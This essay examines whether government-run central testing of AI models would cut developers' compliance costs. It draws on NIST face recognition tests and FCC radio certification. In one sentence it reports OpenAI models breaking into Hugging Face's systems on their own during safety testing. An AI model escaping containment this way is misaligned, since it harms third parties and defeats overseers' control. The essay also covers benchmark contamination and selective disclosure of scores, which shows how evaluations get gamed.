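# Government-run central testing of AI systems and the cost of compliance for developers

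## What central testing is and how it could save developers money

In central testing of AI systems, a public body runs a standard set of tests, or hosts the facility for them, that many developers would otherwise run or buy separately. Governments have long tested or approved products such as aircraft and radio equipment before companies may sell them, but the practice is new for AI. The United Kingdom and the United States have public institutes that test the most capable models, known as frontier models, mostly by agreement with the companies that make them. In China, a developer must pass state testing before it can offer a model to the public.

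Central testing could save developers money by reducing duplicated work. A company with one model and customers in several countries may have to satisfy several authorities, which tend to worry about the same risks, such as whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. If every company builds its own test for these risks and every authority wants a fresh run, they repeat the same work. A government could build the test once. Whether developers would then spend less on compliance, and what would happen to the quality of the testing if they did, depends on details this argument leaves out.

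### Three steps in any test

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides such tests into a capability of interest, a task, a system under test, a set of inputs, a way of grading, a metric and an analysis of the results. To test whether a model can break into computers, for example, the tester writes tasks such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, gives them to the model, has software or an expert check each attempt, and reports the share that succeeded.

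The tester also has to specify exactly which system was tested. Carro and colleagues would include the version, any fine-tuning (further training for a special purpose), the settings, the extra tools and the computing budget. A model with a web browser and a thousand attempts counts as a different system from the same model with neither. Such differences give one authority a defensible reason to refuse another's result.

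*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into three steps: developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks that produces a score, developing the audit means choosing the risk, writing the tasks and deciding how to score them. Collecting the evidence means running the model on the tasks and recording what it does. Just connecting the testing software to the model can take a good deal of engineering. Judging means reading the results, deciding whether they call for more tests or for changes to the model, and writing the report.

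A government can centralise one of the three steps (developing tests, collecting evidence and judging it) and leave the others alone. It can develop a test and publish it for companies to run themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does something close to this with Inspect, its public toolkit for building and running evaluations. A government can instead centralise the collection of evidence by hosting secure computers on which outside specialists run tests of their own design, with a regulator elsewhere reading the results. Or it can leave all the testing to companies or private laboratories and only judge whether the evidence is good enough. Other industries divide these steps in very different ways. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps in American aviation, while for radio devices private auditors collect and judge the security evidence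 and the public body only checks the auditors.

The steps do not come apart cleanly, though. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, point out that a person interpreting a result may need to know a lot about how somebody built the test. They also note that some methods involve patient work on one particular model to draw out everything it can do, so that the people developing the test need as much access to the model as the people running it. A government that takes over a single step therefore creates some new work at the joins: documentation, explanations, a second round of access. (Who ought to do which step is a further matter, on which both groups lean towards public bodies for the most sensitive tests and private testers for much of the rest.)

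### What developers pay for

Compliance cost is everything a developer spends to meet a rule. For testing, it includes building the test, running it, giving the tester secure access to the model, paperwork, fees, and delay. Duplicate testing can multiply almost all of these costs. It happens when another authority or customer does not accept the first result and wants the same property of the same system tested again.

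Running costs are the best documented part, because testers know what they paid for access to models, and they vary widely. *CFAgentBench* (2026) tests agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, on finance work for construction firms. One sweep on two of Anthropic's Claude models would cost an estimated $35 to $57. *EarthVerse* (2026), a test of scientific agents, cost $3,272 to run on Claude Fable 5 and $2,502 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but under $45 on either of two cheap models. The choice of model can affect the cost more than the choice of test. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimates the cost of the hardest level of GAIA, a test of general assistants, at $1,265 on GPT-4.5 and about $9 on DeepSeek-R1.

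Larger test batteries cost more, though perhaps less than one would expect. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 to run one agent through eight benchmarks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts for about $40,000. PaperBench, which requires an agent to replicate twenty machine-learning papers from scratch, is among the most expensive single tests in Hugging Face's survey of testing costs, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), at about $9,500 per evaluation.

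These bills rise because developers repeat tests during development and because a single run is weak evidence. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass over a software-engineering benchmark costs from several hundred dollars to more than $2,200, and a development cycle can involve dozens of passes. Thirty passes at $2,200 each would cost $66,000. Hugging Face notes that on one benchmark of customer-service agents, performance can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when measured by consistency over eight runs. Repeating the whole $40,000 exercise eight times would cost about $320,000.

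Still, these are small sums for a company whose model cost $50 million to $100 million to train, by Hugging Face's figures. They are also mostly the list prices that outsiders pay, and a developer running its own model presumably pays less. If computing were the only compliance cost, central testing would help the largest developers very little. It would do more for small firms and for outside testers, who do run out of money.

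The case for a large saving therefore has to rest on the other parts, for which there are far fewer figures. Thurnherr and colleagues say that the cost of building a test depends on how much data it needs, the price of the experts who gather and analyse the data, and computing, but they give no dollar amounts. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), someone asked the testing company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive said that to do this responsibly, the company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. For a test with twenty flaws, that information would cost $1 million to $2 million, before any spending on coding. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) gives a rough indication of the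 cost of a standing team. METR, an independent evaluator, told donors it could make good use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of three lines of work. That funding request covers a good deal of research, so it isn't the price of a test.

A central tester has to keep its access to models secure. That access can range from asking questions and reading the answers to inspecting a model's internal workings, and the deeper it goes, the more damage a leak would do. Even shallow access carries risk. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in March 2026 attackers stole a METR key to publicly available models and used up $600,000 of credits. The tester also has to contain the models. In July 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems on their own during safety testing. Neither incident shows how much secure access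 would cost, but both suggest that spending too little on it could cost more in the end.

None of these works gives the cost of secure access, paperwork, fees or delay, or counts how often authorities demand the same test twice. Officials have, however, estimated some compliance costs for the European Union's AI Act. The closest evidence on repeated testing is a complaint in Hugging Face's survey that a developer pays for a set of tests, then an academic group, an auditor and a journalist each pay to run part of it again. Most of this duplication is voluntary and developers don't pay for most of it, so it is weak evidence of what a company would save if regulators accepted each other's results.

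### A worked example with invented numbers

With so many real prices missing, an invented case is the best way to see the mechanism. Every number in this part is invented.

Six developers each have one model, and each must satisfy three authorities that want to know the same thing about it. Each developer builds its own test, for $2m. It then runs the test separately for each authority, at $0.3m for the run (staff included) and $0.2m for secure access each time. So each developer pays

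$2m + 3 × ($0.3m + $0.2m) = $3.5m,

and the six together pay $21m.

If a government instead builds one test and runs it once on each model, and all three authorities accept the result, each developer pays $0.2m for access and saves $3.3m. Taxpayers pay $2m to build the test and $0.3m to run it on each of the six models, or $3.8m in all.

Developers as a group now spend $19.8m less, of which $16m is a real saving. The other $3.8m is a cost transfer, because taxpayers now pay it instead. The $16m comes from work that nobody does any more, namely five of the six tests that developers built and twelve of the eighteen runs, with the access that went with them. Developers would still gain if the government charged them a fee that recovered its full cost. Each would pay about $0.63m on top of its $0.2m and be some $2.7m better off than before. If there were only one developer and one authority,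 the developer's bill would also fall, from $2.5m to $0.2m, but taxpayers would pay the whole $2.3m difference and society would save nothing.

These figures hold only if all three authorities accept the government's result. If none does, each developer pays its old $3.5m plus $0.2m for one more round of access, a total of $3.7m, and taxpayers spend $3.8m on a seventh version of the same test. The outcome is less obvious if only one or two accept it.

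| Invented figures, $ million | Each developer pays | Taxpayers pay | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No central test | 3.5 | 0 | 21.0 |
| Central test, no authority accepts it | 3.7 | 3.8 | 26.0 |
| One authority accepts it | 3.2 | 3.8 | 23.0 |
| Two accept it | 2.7 | 3.8 | 20.0 |
| All three accept it | 0.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 |

If only one authority accepts the central test, developers are slightly better off than if the government had done nothing, but society is worse off. If two accept it, society barely breaks even. Nearly all the gain comes when the last authority accepts, because a developer still has to build its own test if even one authority doesn't. Partial acceptance is therefore worth much less than it looks, at least where building the test is the main expense.

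The government could instead publish the test and let developers run it. If the three authorities accept the same test but each still requires a separate run, each developer pays $1.5m and taxpayers pay $2m, bringing total spending by developers and taxpayers to $11m. That achieves $10m of the $16m real saving without a government laboratory. However, it also loses whatever benefits the laboratory offered, because developers can see the questions in advance and collect the evidence on themselves.

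Delay can also cancel the saving. If each day that a finished model waits for release costs its developer $0.5m, the $3.3m saving is gone after 6.6 extra days. Only time beyond what testing took before counts as extra, and the old process may have been slow, since the developer's own testing took time and three authorities working one after another might take longer than one laboratory. But a two-week queue at the public tester would leave every developer in the example worse off, even if the tester charged no fee and others fully accepted its results.

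The running cost, for which there are good public figures, has little effect on the savings. If it were a tenth as high, each developer would still save about $2.5m. The savings depend more on the cost of building the tests, who accepts the results and how quickly the testing is done.

### Four aims that pull against each other

Central testing is hard because its supporters want more than lower costs for developers, which a government could achieve by approving every model without a meaningful test. They also want the tests to be good and the tester to be independent, and they need developers to trust the tester enough to hand over their models.

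Better testing costs more, as the price of repeat runs shows, and testers can save only so much. With fixed question-and-answer tests, they can often cut computing by more than 99% and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agents, Hugging Face estimates that computing can be cut by a factor of only two to three and a half. Even a correct ranking may not be enough for a safety test, which is often meant to catch dangerous behaviour that a model rarely shows.

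Standardisation can also lower the quality of testing, because a single official test gives every developer the same target. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the networking company Cisco, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. The usual remedy is for the tester to keep the test data secret so that developers cannot train on it, but a developer that fails then has to trust that the test was fair. Some duplicate testing is also useful because a second tester may catch the first one's mistakes, so a government that abolishes all of it saves money partly by giving up a check on its own work.

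Independence means freedom from influence by the developer, politicians or anyone else with a stake in the result. Private testers find it hard to be independent of developers because most testing before release is voluntary. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers "have to stay on their good side". Some try to keep their distance. The auditor AVERI, for example, refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts credits from several of them for using their models, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). As OpenAI and Anthropic expand their work with outside evaluators, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports questions about both the science and the field's independence.

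Publicly funded testers do not depend on developers for money. This can make public funding worthwhile even though, in the worked example, it appears only to shift the cost of testing. But it makes testers depend on whoever sets the budget. Thurnherr and colleagues worry that public institutes may lose funding and, if they are the only competent testers, become a single point of failure. Stein and colleagues describe public bodies' resources as inflexible, which suggests that these bodies may be slow, and even a week's delay mattered in the worked example.

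Developer trust is a developer's confidence that the tester will protect its secrets, test competently and not misuse the findings. Where testing is voluntary, the other three aims depend on this trust, because a wary developer can hand over less. Testers told Axios that they sometimes get days with a model when they used to get weeks. Researchers often share one connection with other testers, under a usage cap that rules out large or thorough tests. A public body with such limited access may be independent and still learn very little. Legal powers would give it more access, but a company that cooperates only because it must has no reason to volunteer what a good tester would want to know.

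There is no formula for trading one aim off against another, and existing schemes have made quite different choices. Comparing them requires knowing who paid, who accepted the result, how long the test took from the developer's request to the decision, and what it measured. Who paid matters because a scheme may shift costs to someone else without reducing them. Acceptance matters because a certificate that nobody else honours adds to the developer's costs. What the test measured matters because a quick and widely accepted test of the wrong thing reduces costs without showing whether the system is safe. Independence and trust are harder to observe directly. The best evidence is usually who could overrule or defund the tester, how much access developers gave it, and whether they could have refused.

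## Face recognition: a government laboratory that tests every vendor's algorithm

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested commercial face recognition software for more than two decades, which makes this the longest-running case of a government centrally testing AI products. NIST is a science laboratory inside the Department of Commerce and has no power to regulate. Vendors send it their algorithms, and NIST runs them all on the same photographs, which the vendors never see, and publishes the error rates under the vendors' names. (It also runs a programme for encryption products and houses the federal AI testing centre known until 2026 as CAISI.)

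The tests grew out of research by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics* (Jackson, 2007) reports that the single algorithm tested in 1993 wrongly rejected 79 of every 100 genuine matches, at a setting that let through one impostor in a thousand. The figure fell to 54 by 1997 and averaged 20 in NIST's first Face Recognition Vendor Test in 2002. Ten companies entered that test, which according to NIST used 121,589 images of 37,437 people. NIST has since renamed the programme the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation and moved related work, such as measuring image quality, into a sister programme.

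### From submission to published result

Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), any company, university or research institute that develops face recognition can enter, but not anonymously. An applicant posts a signed paper form with business cards attached, then sends its software encrypted and in compiled form, which a computer can run but a person can't easily read. The software doesn't have to be on sale. The agreement lists no fee, but participants give up any claim to compensation for their labour and equipment.

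*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes the next steps. NIST first checks that the software gives the same output on its computers as on the developer's. It then times the software, and if the program is too slow or crashes, NIST stops and asks for a better version. Once the software passes these checks, NIST runs the full evaluation, then writes and publishes the report. The software may not contact any outside server. If NIST catches it trying to, NIST halts all of that organisation's tests and deletes the organisation's reports.

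The test photographs include mugshots, visa pictures, uncontrolled "wild" images and child exploitation imagery. NIST supplies no training images, although public samples of some types exist. Developers in most countries cannot legally possess child exploitation imagery, so a government host can run tests on it that they could not run themselves.

A developer may submit a new algorithm once every four months. The 2025 update of NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016) still gave this interval for the main tests. Grother and colleagues say the limit saves computing and slows the rate at which developers can tune to the test data. Developers can tune even though the photographs are hidden, because every published score reveals a little information about them. A developer that could submit twenty variants a week could keep whichever happened to score best on NIST's collection, which is much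 harder with three submissions a year.

NIST publishes error rates for whole image collections, particular groups of people and types of image, along with speed and memory use. It updates the comparison each time it finishes testing a new algorithm. Developers can withdraw without trace only until NIST receives their software, so they can't wait for their scores before deciding whether to take part.

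### False matches and false non-matches

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a set of numbers, called a template, and compares two templates to produce a similarity score. The system's owner chooses a threshold, as NIST explains in its teaching slides, and the software treats any pair of photographs that scores above it as the same person. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people score above the threshold, and a false non-match occurs when two photographs of one person score below it.

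Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester has 1,000 pairs of photographs showing the same person and 1,000,000 pairs showing different people. At a strict threshold, the software wrongly rejects 10 of the same-person pairs and wrongly accepts 1 of the different-person pairs. The false non-match rate is 10 in 1,000, or 1%, and the false match rate is one in a million. If the owner lowers the threshold, the same algorithm might wrongly reject 4 pairs and wrongly accept 20. The false non-match rate falls to 0.4%, but the software lets through twenty times as many impostors. A vendor could therefore advertise almost any false non-match rate by omitting the false match rate, so a fair comparison has to hold one rate fixed.

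NIST's standard test of one-to-one verification, which compares one photograph with another, fixes the false match rate at one in a million. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports a March 2026 result for Iris ID, a newcomer that placed just ahead of the middle of the field. Its algorithm did best on border photographs, with a false non-match rate of 0.0108. If that rate held at airport gates used by 50,000 honest travellers a day, the gates would turn away about 540 of them.

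Searching a database, or one-to-many identification, is harder. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of 12 million photographs would produce about twelve false matches for somebody who isn't in the database. Much then depends on what the operator does with the candidates. A slide by Grother shows eight candidates with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. A human reviewer might look at all eight or, under a different policy, only at the one that scores above 3.0.

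### Participation and results

Participation has grown from ten companies in 2002 to hundreds of developers. Neurotechnology, a vendor, counted 451 algorithms, one per developer, in the one-to-one results it reviewed in October 2026. The best algorithms are now hard to tell apart on the older tests. Competition has moved towards difficult images, demographic differences and performance in operation, according to *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026). In April 2025, Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reported that NEC had an error rate of 0.07% in searches of a database of 12 million mugshots.

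It is hard to say how much of this progress is due to the testing. An interviewee in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) credited NIST with making "everyone compete" and doubted that the technology would have got so far without it. That is plausible, since publishing each vendor's results by name gives engineers a score to beat. But the same article mentions the spread of cameras, which helped build large collections of photographs that would have helped vendors even without a government laboratory.

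Growth has also made NIST more selective about which algorithms it tests. It already required developers to show high accuracy in one-to-one verification before entering the database search test, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019). In October 2026 it set a new minimum accuracy for newcomers (Singal, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, 2026). Because the test is free, NIST has to ration computing by means other than price, and an accuracy threshold most disadvantages developers with weak algorithms.

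### The 2019 study of demographic differences

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups of people. In another invented example, 90% of comparisons involve one group, with 0.5 false matches per million, and 10% involve another, with 5.5 per million. The overall rate is one in a million, but the second group's rate is eleven times the first's.

In December 2019 NIST published a study of how face recognition accuracy differs by sex, age, and race or country. NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people, from four collections. It found that the accuracy of most of the algorithms varied widely between groups. The study was the first report to quantify demographic differences in database searches, according to NIST's bulletin *NIST Releases First of-its-Kind Report Detailing Demographic Differences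 in Face Recognition Algorithms*.

For the database searches, NIST used 1.6 million FBI mugshots and found higher false positive rates for African American women. False positives matter especially here because they could lead to false accusations (NIST, 2019). Some algorithms did not show this pattern, and the most equitable were also among the most accurate.

Defenders of the technology emphasized that last finding. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, stressed that some highly accurate search algorithms had "undetectable" differences in false positives, and that most algorithms had lower false-negative rates for black men than for white men. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* counted six suppliers whose search algorithms had undetectable differences in false positives, some of which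 already supplied the government. These results are good reasons to buy from those six, but they do little to reassure someone whose police force bought from another supplier. Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reports that differences remained in the September 2026 results.

Still, the two sides were arguing from the same numbers, which is unusual in a dispute about bias in AI. A single vendor would have had little reason to pay for such a study and could not have run its competitors' software, whereas NIST already had the algorithms and the photographs.

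### What vendors save and what they still pay for

No one has published an estimate of what the programme saves vendors. The largest saving must come from the test data, since a private company would struggle to assemble millions of reliably identified border photographs and mugshots. Buyers may save even more. If ten agencies each wanted to compare all 451 algorithms, they would have to run 4,510 evaluations between them, but NIST can run 451 and give all ten the same results.

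Vendors gain partly because costs shift to the government, which pays for the laboratory. The Department of Homeland Security, for instance, sponsored the evaluation described in *CHEXIA-FACE Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* (Grother and Ngan, 2016). Vendors pay to adapt their software to NIST's programming interface and to Linux. This cost matters to a small company but is presumably minor compared with the cost of developing the algorithm.

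Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* describes a NIST evaluation as a minimum expectation, and sometimes an explicit requirement, for many public and private contracts. A NIST score allows a vendor to compete for these contracts, but the buyer may still want to run its own trial with its own cameras, lighting and staff. NIST tests the matching software on stored photographs, so a vendor selling a complete airport gate has to show separately that the gate works.

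*Biometric testing gets tougher as real-world demands grow* (Burt, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security and European regulators are raising their requirements alongside NIST. *Input wanted on draft standard update for operational biometric systems testing* (Burt, 2026) reports that an international standards committee has drafted new rules for testing biometric systems in operation. Most of this testing seems to cover different things from NIST's, so vendors would have to pay for it however good NIST's laboratory was. Duplicate testing is a more serious possibility in Europe. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* mentions a proposal for the EU to build its own biometric evaluation platform. If that platform repeated NIST's measurements on European photographs and neither side accepted the other's results, vendors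 would do the integration work twice.

Delays have mostly been short. NIST takes submissions all year, first come, first served, and in 2020 it was updating its search results about once a month. But vendors depend on a single laboratory, and in the summer of 2025, as Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade, July FRTE* reported, NIST suspended all its face and iris testing until 8 September to install new computers and datasets. A vendor that needed a new score for a bid during those weeks had to wait.

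### Trust in the tester and in the scores

Vendors submit their best algorithms to NIST unpaid, despite a fair chance that the results will embarrass them publicly. They do so partly because buyers ask for the scores and partly because NIST learns very little about how the software works. It receives compiled "black-box" libraries, so its reports do not describe how the algorithms operate (NIST, 2020). NIST also promises to protect the software as confidential business information, use it only for the agreed test and share it with nobody else without permission.

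Developers seem to find the testing fair. Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT* reports that even some developers of the lowest-ranked algorithms consider the programme credible. The tables don't suggest favouritism towards American companies, although the same article notes that NIST's mission is to promote American industrial competitiveness, which might worry a foreign vendor. In July 2025 the American company Paravision claimed the best overall result among vendors from the Americas and Europe, so vendors from other regions may have ranked higher.

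The scores may not describe the software a customer uses. The algorithms are mostly laboratory prototypes, and the entry rules do not require a prototype to match the product sold. NIST's speed measurements would show if a version was far too slow to sell, but buyers still have to check that they are getting the version NIST tested. NIST also keeps only each developer's two latest algorithms on its active list and may not run older ones on new photographs, so an agency with five-year-old software may have no current score for it.

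Conditions in use can also be much worse than in the test. In 2002, NIST found that performance on outdoor images was only about half as good as on indoor ones. An accurate match can still do harm if a police officer treats it as proof. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* traces harms to technical errors and to the ways people use the systems, but NIST's test can measure only the errors.

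NIST answers the charge that its tests are artificial by saying that they try to mimic real use, even if many of the algorithms are prototypes. Customers almost always use face recognition software as delivered, without retraining it on their own data, so NIST does not let the software learn from its photographs either. It also compares images of different types, such as a photograph taken in uncontrolled conditions with a visa picture, because passport gates have to. This is a good answer, and it supports using the scores to choose between vendors. The scores are less useful for predicting how many people a particular camera in a particular station will misidentify, so a buyer who wants to know that has to test the camera.

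NIST doesn't certify algorithms or set a pass mark for their use, and it requires vendors that cite their results to add that NIST does not endorse them. Vendors can still overstate what the results show. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its latest result "reinforces leadership in trusted biometrics", although NIST had measured accuracy and speed, not trustworthiness. NIST benefits from leaving the decision to buyers, because it never has to tell a company that it may not sell its product. If it did, vendors might be warier of the laboratory and lobby harder over its methods.

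### A sealed examination for language models

Tests of language models have the problems that NIST's rules were designed to prevent. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) collects examples. When researchers wrote new school mathematics problems to mirror a popular public benchmark, accuracy fell by up to 13% for some families of models, which suggests that those models had partly learned the public questions. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, companies tested up to 27 private variants before releasing one, and disclosed only the best score. Two models made the same number of errors on the original mathematics benchmark, but after researchers corrected its faulty questions, one made eight times as many errors as the other.

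Cruz and Aji propose an examination modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. A committee collects tasks, keeps even their type secret, and publishes a digital fingerprint of the sealed tasks so that outsiders can later check that nobody altered them. Developers commit to one version of a model before seeing any tasks. The organisers run every entry through the same software, with the same limits on time and output length, then release the tasks and the scoring code. A first trial might have five to ten tasks with 100 to 500 questions each.

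Cruz and Aji's proposed examination needs a central host, as NIST's tests do, because developers who ran it themselves would have to see the questions and could choose the settings that favoured their own models. The host need not be a government, and Cruz and Aji don't propose that it should be. They haven't run a trial, so the evidence shows that the problem is real but not that their solution works. They also admit that a bug in the host's software would affect everyone's score, so the organisers would have to fix it and run every entry again.

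Frontier models differ from face recognition algorithms most in how testers can access them. A face recognition algorithm is a compact program that NIST can run on its own computers, cut off from the internet. A frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces) are among its developer's most valuable secrets, and running them takes expensive hardware. Most developers of closed models would rather let the host send questions to the company's servers. Cruz and Aji allow this but rate the results as weaker evidence, because the host can't tell whether the company has changed the model or is passing questions to an undisclosed component.

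Testing a model on its developer's server also exposes the test questions. NIST can reuse the same photographs on hundreds of algorithms because the software cannot send them back to its developer. A developer could keep any question that reaches its server and train on it, even after promising not to. Cruz and Aji accept that questions can be used only briefly, and release them after each round. That works for school mathematics but may not for dangerous capabilities, and publishing those questions could also help attackers. They therefore suggest delaying the release of sensitive tasks or partly redacting them.

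Language models are also harder to score than face recognition algorithms. NIST can check its records to see whether two photographs show the same person, but testers have to judge whether a model gives meaningful help to someone building a weapon. Their answer may change with the tools and the number of attempts they allow. A language model can also give different answers to the same question, so the host must fix its settings or average several runs.

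A government could recover most of NIST's advantages by persuading developers to install their models on isolated computers that it controls. Otherwise it would have to keep buying new test questions. Some, such as those built on unpublished software flaws, are very expensive and could become unusable after a single test on a developer's own servers.

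## Radio equipment: a government laboratory that handed approval to private certifiers

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) writes the technical rules for nearly every device sold in the United States that emits radio energy. A badly built phone or garage-door opener can interfere with other people's signals, so companies may not sell devices that break the rules. Riskier devices also need approval before sale. The FCC used to grant that approval itself, but it handed the job to private companies between 1998 and 2015. NIST, by contrast, still runs its face recognition tests in its own laboratory.

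Even before 1998, the FCC did little of the testing. A manufacturer tested its device against the government's requirements, or paid a private laboratory to, then sent the results to the FCC, whose engineers reviewed them and sometimes asked for a sample. Manufacturers still pay for laboratory tests, so handing approval to private certifiers could change only what they paid for the review and how long they waited for it.

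### From one approver to dozens

The FCC first cut the number of devices that needed its approval. In April 1998, *Streamlining the Equipment Authorization Process* let manufacturers approve more of their own products, such as video recorders and microwave ovens. The FCC expected applications to fall from about 3,500 a year to 1,800, and manufacturers to save at least $100 million. Application fees explain very little of that saving. They ranged from $350 for a receiver to $895 for most unlicensed consumer devices, so 1,700 fewer applications would save about $1.5 million a year at most. The FCC was presumably counting mainly less paperwork and earlier sales.

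The FCC's *1998 Biennial Regulatory Review* (December 1998) opened approval of the remaining, riskier devices to private certifiers, whose decisions would count the same as the FCC's. The FCC thought that manufacturers could choose a faster or closer certifier and that competition would keep fees reasonable. It also wanted to move staff from reviewing applications to enforcing the rules. Trade was another reason, because new agreements with Europe and the Asia-Pacific countries required each side to accept approvals from the other's certifiers. Devices sold in America still had to meet American rules, but a certifier in Europe could now confirm that they did.

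Some companies thought the plan did not go far enough. Cisco wanted manufacturers to approve their own telephone-network equipment, which poses no risk of radio interference. Others expected the plan to raise costs. SEA predicted that certifiers would insist on retesting everything to prove their impartiality, and Mobile Engineering pointed to the cost of becoming accredited. The FCC set no limit on certifiers' fees. It answered that certifiers could accept test results from manufacturers and outside laboratories, and that slow or expensive certifiers would lose business.

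The first 13 private certifiers won recognition in June 2000, according to the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology and Common Carrier Bureau Announce the Designation* (2000). The FCC still accepted most kinds of application itself, so manufacturers usually had a choice. By the 2011 fiscal year, private certifiers were approving about 98% of products, according to the FCC's *Amendment of Parts 0, 1, 2, and 15 of the Commission's Rules* (2013). Some of the rest had to go to the FCC because private certifiers weren't allowed to handle them. The FCC's *Amendment of Parts 0, 1, 2, and 15 of the Commission's Rules* (2014) ended the agency's own approvals. The FCC stopped taking applications on 13 July 2015, according to Kelley Drye's *New FCC Equipment Authorization Rules to Take Effect July 13, 2015* (2015).

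That 98% is the best evidence that manufacturers found private certifiers better value overall, but the certifiers might have done less well against a properly funded public laboratory. eWeek's *Take a Number* reports that Michael Powell, then the FCC's chairman, told Congress that the agency's laboratory was "in growing disrepair" and that the agency could lose some 40% of its engineering talent to retirement within four years.

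### What happened to delay, fees and volume

No clean before-and-after measurement shows how the handover affected approval times. The FCC had already cut its processing time from 55 days to 35 by itself, according to Electronic Design's *Streamlining the FCC Equipment Authorization Process*. Wider self-approval, electronic filing and private certification then arrived within about two years of one another. Electronic filing alone must have saved time, since paper applications had gone first to Pittsburgh and then to the FCC's laboratory in Maryland, where staff logged them by hand. For the later period, the FCC estimates that a certifier spends 8.1 hours completing and evaluating an average application, but that excludes time spent waiting in a queue, which could still be weeks.

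It's also unclear how much a shorter wait was worth. eWeek quotes an industry estimate that a company could lose as much as $1 million a day if it had to hold back a new device for 60 days. At that rate, one day's delay would cost more than a thousand times the highest application fee. Yet Electronic Design says most manufacturers used to seek approval while they prepared for production, so the review delayed them little or not at all. The wait mattered more as products began to sell for shorter periods. For a device that sells for six months, 35 days is about a fifth of its time on the market.

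Manufacturers stopped paying the FCC for approvals and paid certifiers instead, but nobody has systematically compared the certifiers' prices with the old fees. Cisco and HP worried that certifiers would charge extra for fast service. The FCC replied that the companies had offered no evidence and that manufacturers could choose among 36 certifiers. The FCC had expected the final step to have no effect on applicants' costs, because nearly all of them were already using private certifiers.

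Applications reached just over 32,000 in 2021, according to the FCC's *Equipment Authorization System Updates* (2023). That is about nine times the number in the late 1990s, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same kinds of filing. At 8.1 hours each, reviewing 32,000 applications would take about 259,000 hours, or a year's work for some 130 full-time reviewers. The 1,800 applications that the FCC expected in 1998 would have needed about seven reviewers. The FCC couldn't get money to repair its laboratory, so it would have struggled to hire about 120 more. Private certifiers could grow with demand because applicants paid for each review, and this may have done more to prevent delay than any difference in efficiency.

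### What the FCC kept

The FCC still writes the rules, and only it can waive them or punish companies that break them. It also kept control of the hard cases. At first, private certifiers could not approve a device if no rule covered it or if it was unclear how the rules applied. The FCC later let certifiers handle some of these devices if they asked it for guidance first, and since 2015 they have been able to handle all of them on similar terms. For some products, such as wireless equipment that has to detect radar signals and move to another frequency, the FCC tested a sample in its own laboratory before it allowed an approval.

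This arrangement exists because a certifier can reliably apply only a settled test. The FCC explained that some devices were not yet technically "mature" enough for unrestricted private approval, and that it would reduce its role in a category once that category became routine. Similarly, the lightest self-approval procedure covered equipment with an excellent record of compliance, a well-understood test and a low risk of interference, such as television receivers.

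The FCC uses accreditation to control laboratories that it doesn't run. Other organisations inspect the laboratories, and the FCC decides which inspectors to trust. The 2014 order extended accreditation to every laboratory that tests devices for certification and required reassessment at least every two years. One firm, dB Technology, objected that this would burden small laboratories and that nobody had linked unaccredited laboratories to faulty equipment. The FCC thought the burden was small compared with the cost of interference or of pulling a product from the market.

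Certifiers must also retest samples of at least 5% of the devices they have approved, which would be about 1,600 devices a year on 32,000 approvals. But a certifier has little reason to find its own mistakes, and a manufacturer can send a "golden sample" built more carefully than the devices in shops. The FCC considered having certifiers check one another's work but feared that they would use the checks to discredit competitors. Instead, it gave itself the power to choose which devices certifiers retest. It also required manufacturers to provide, on request, a voucher that the tester can exchange for a device in a shop, or to let the tester pick one at random from a factory or warehouse.

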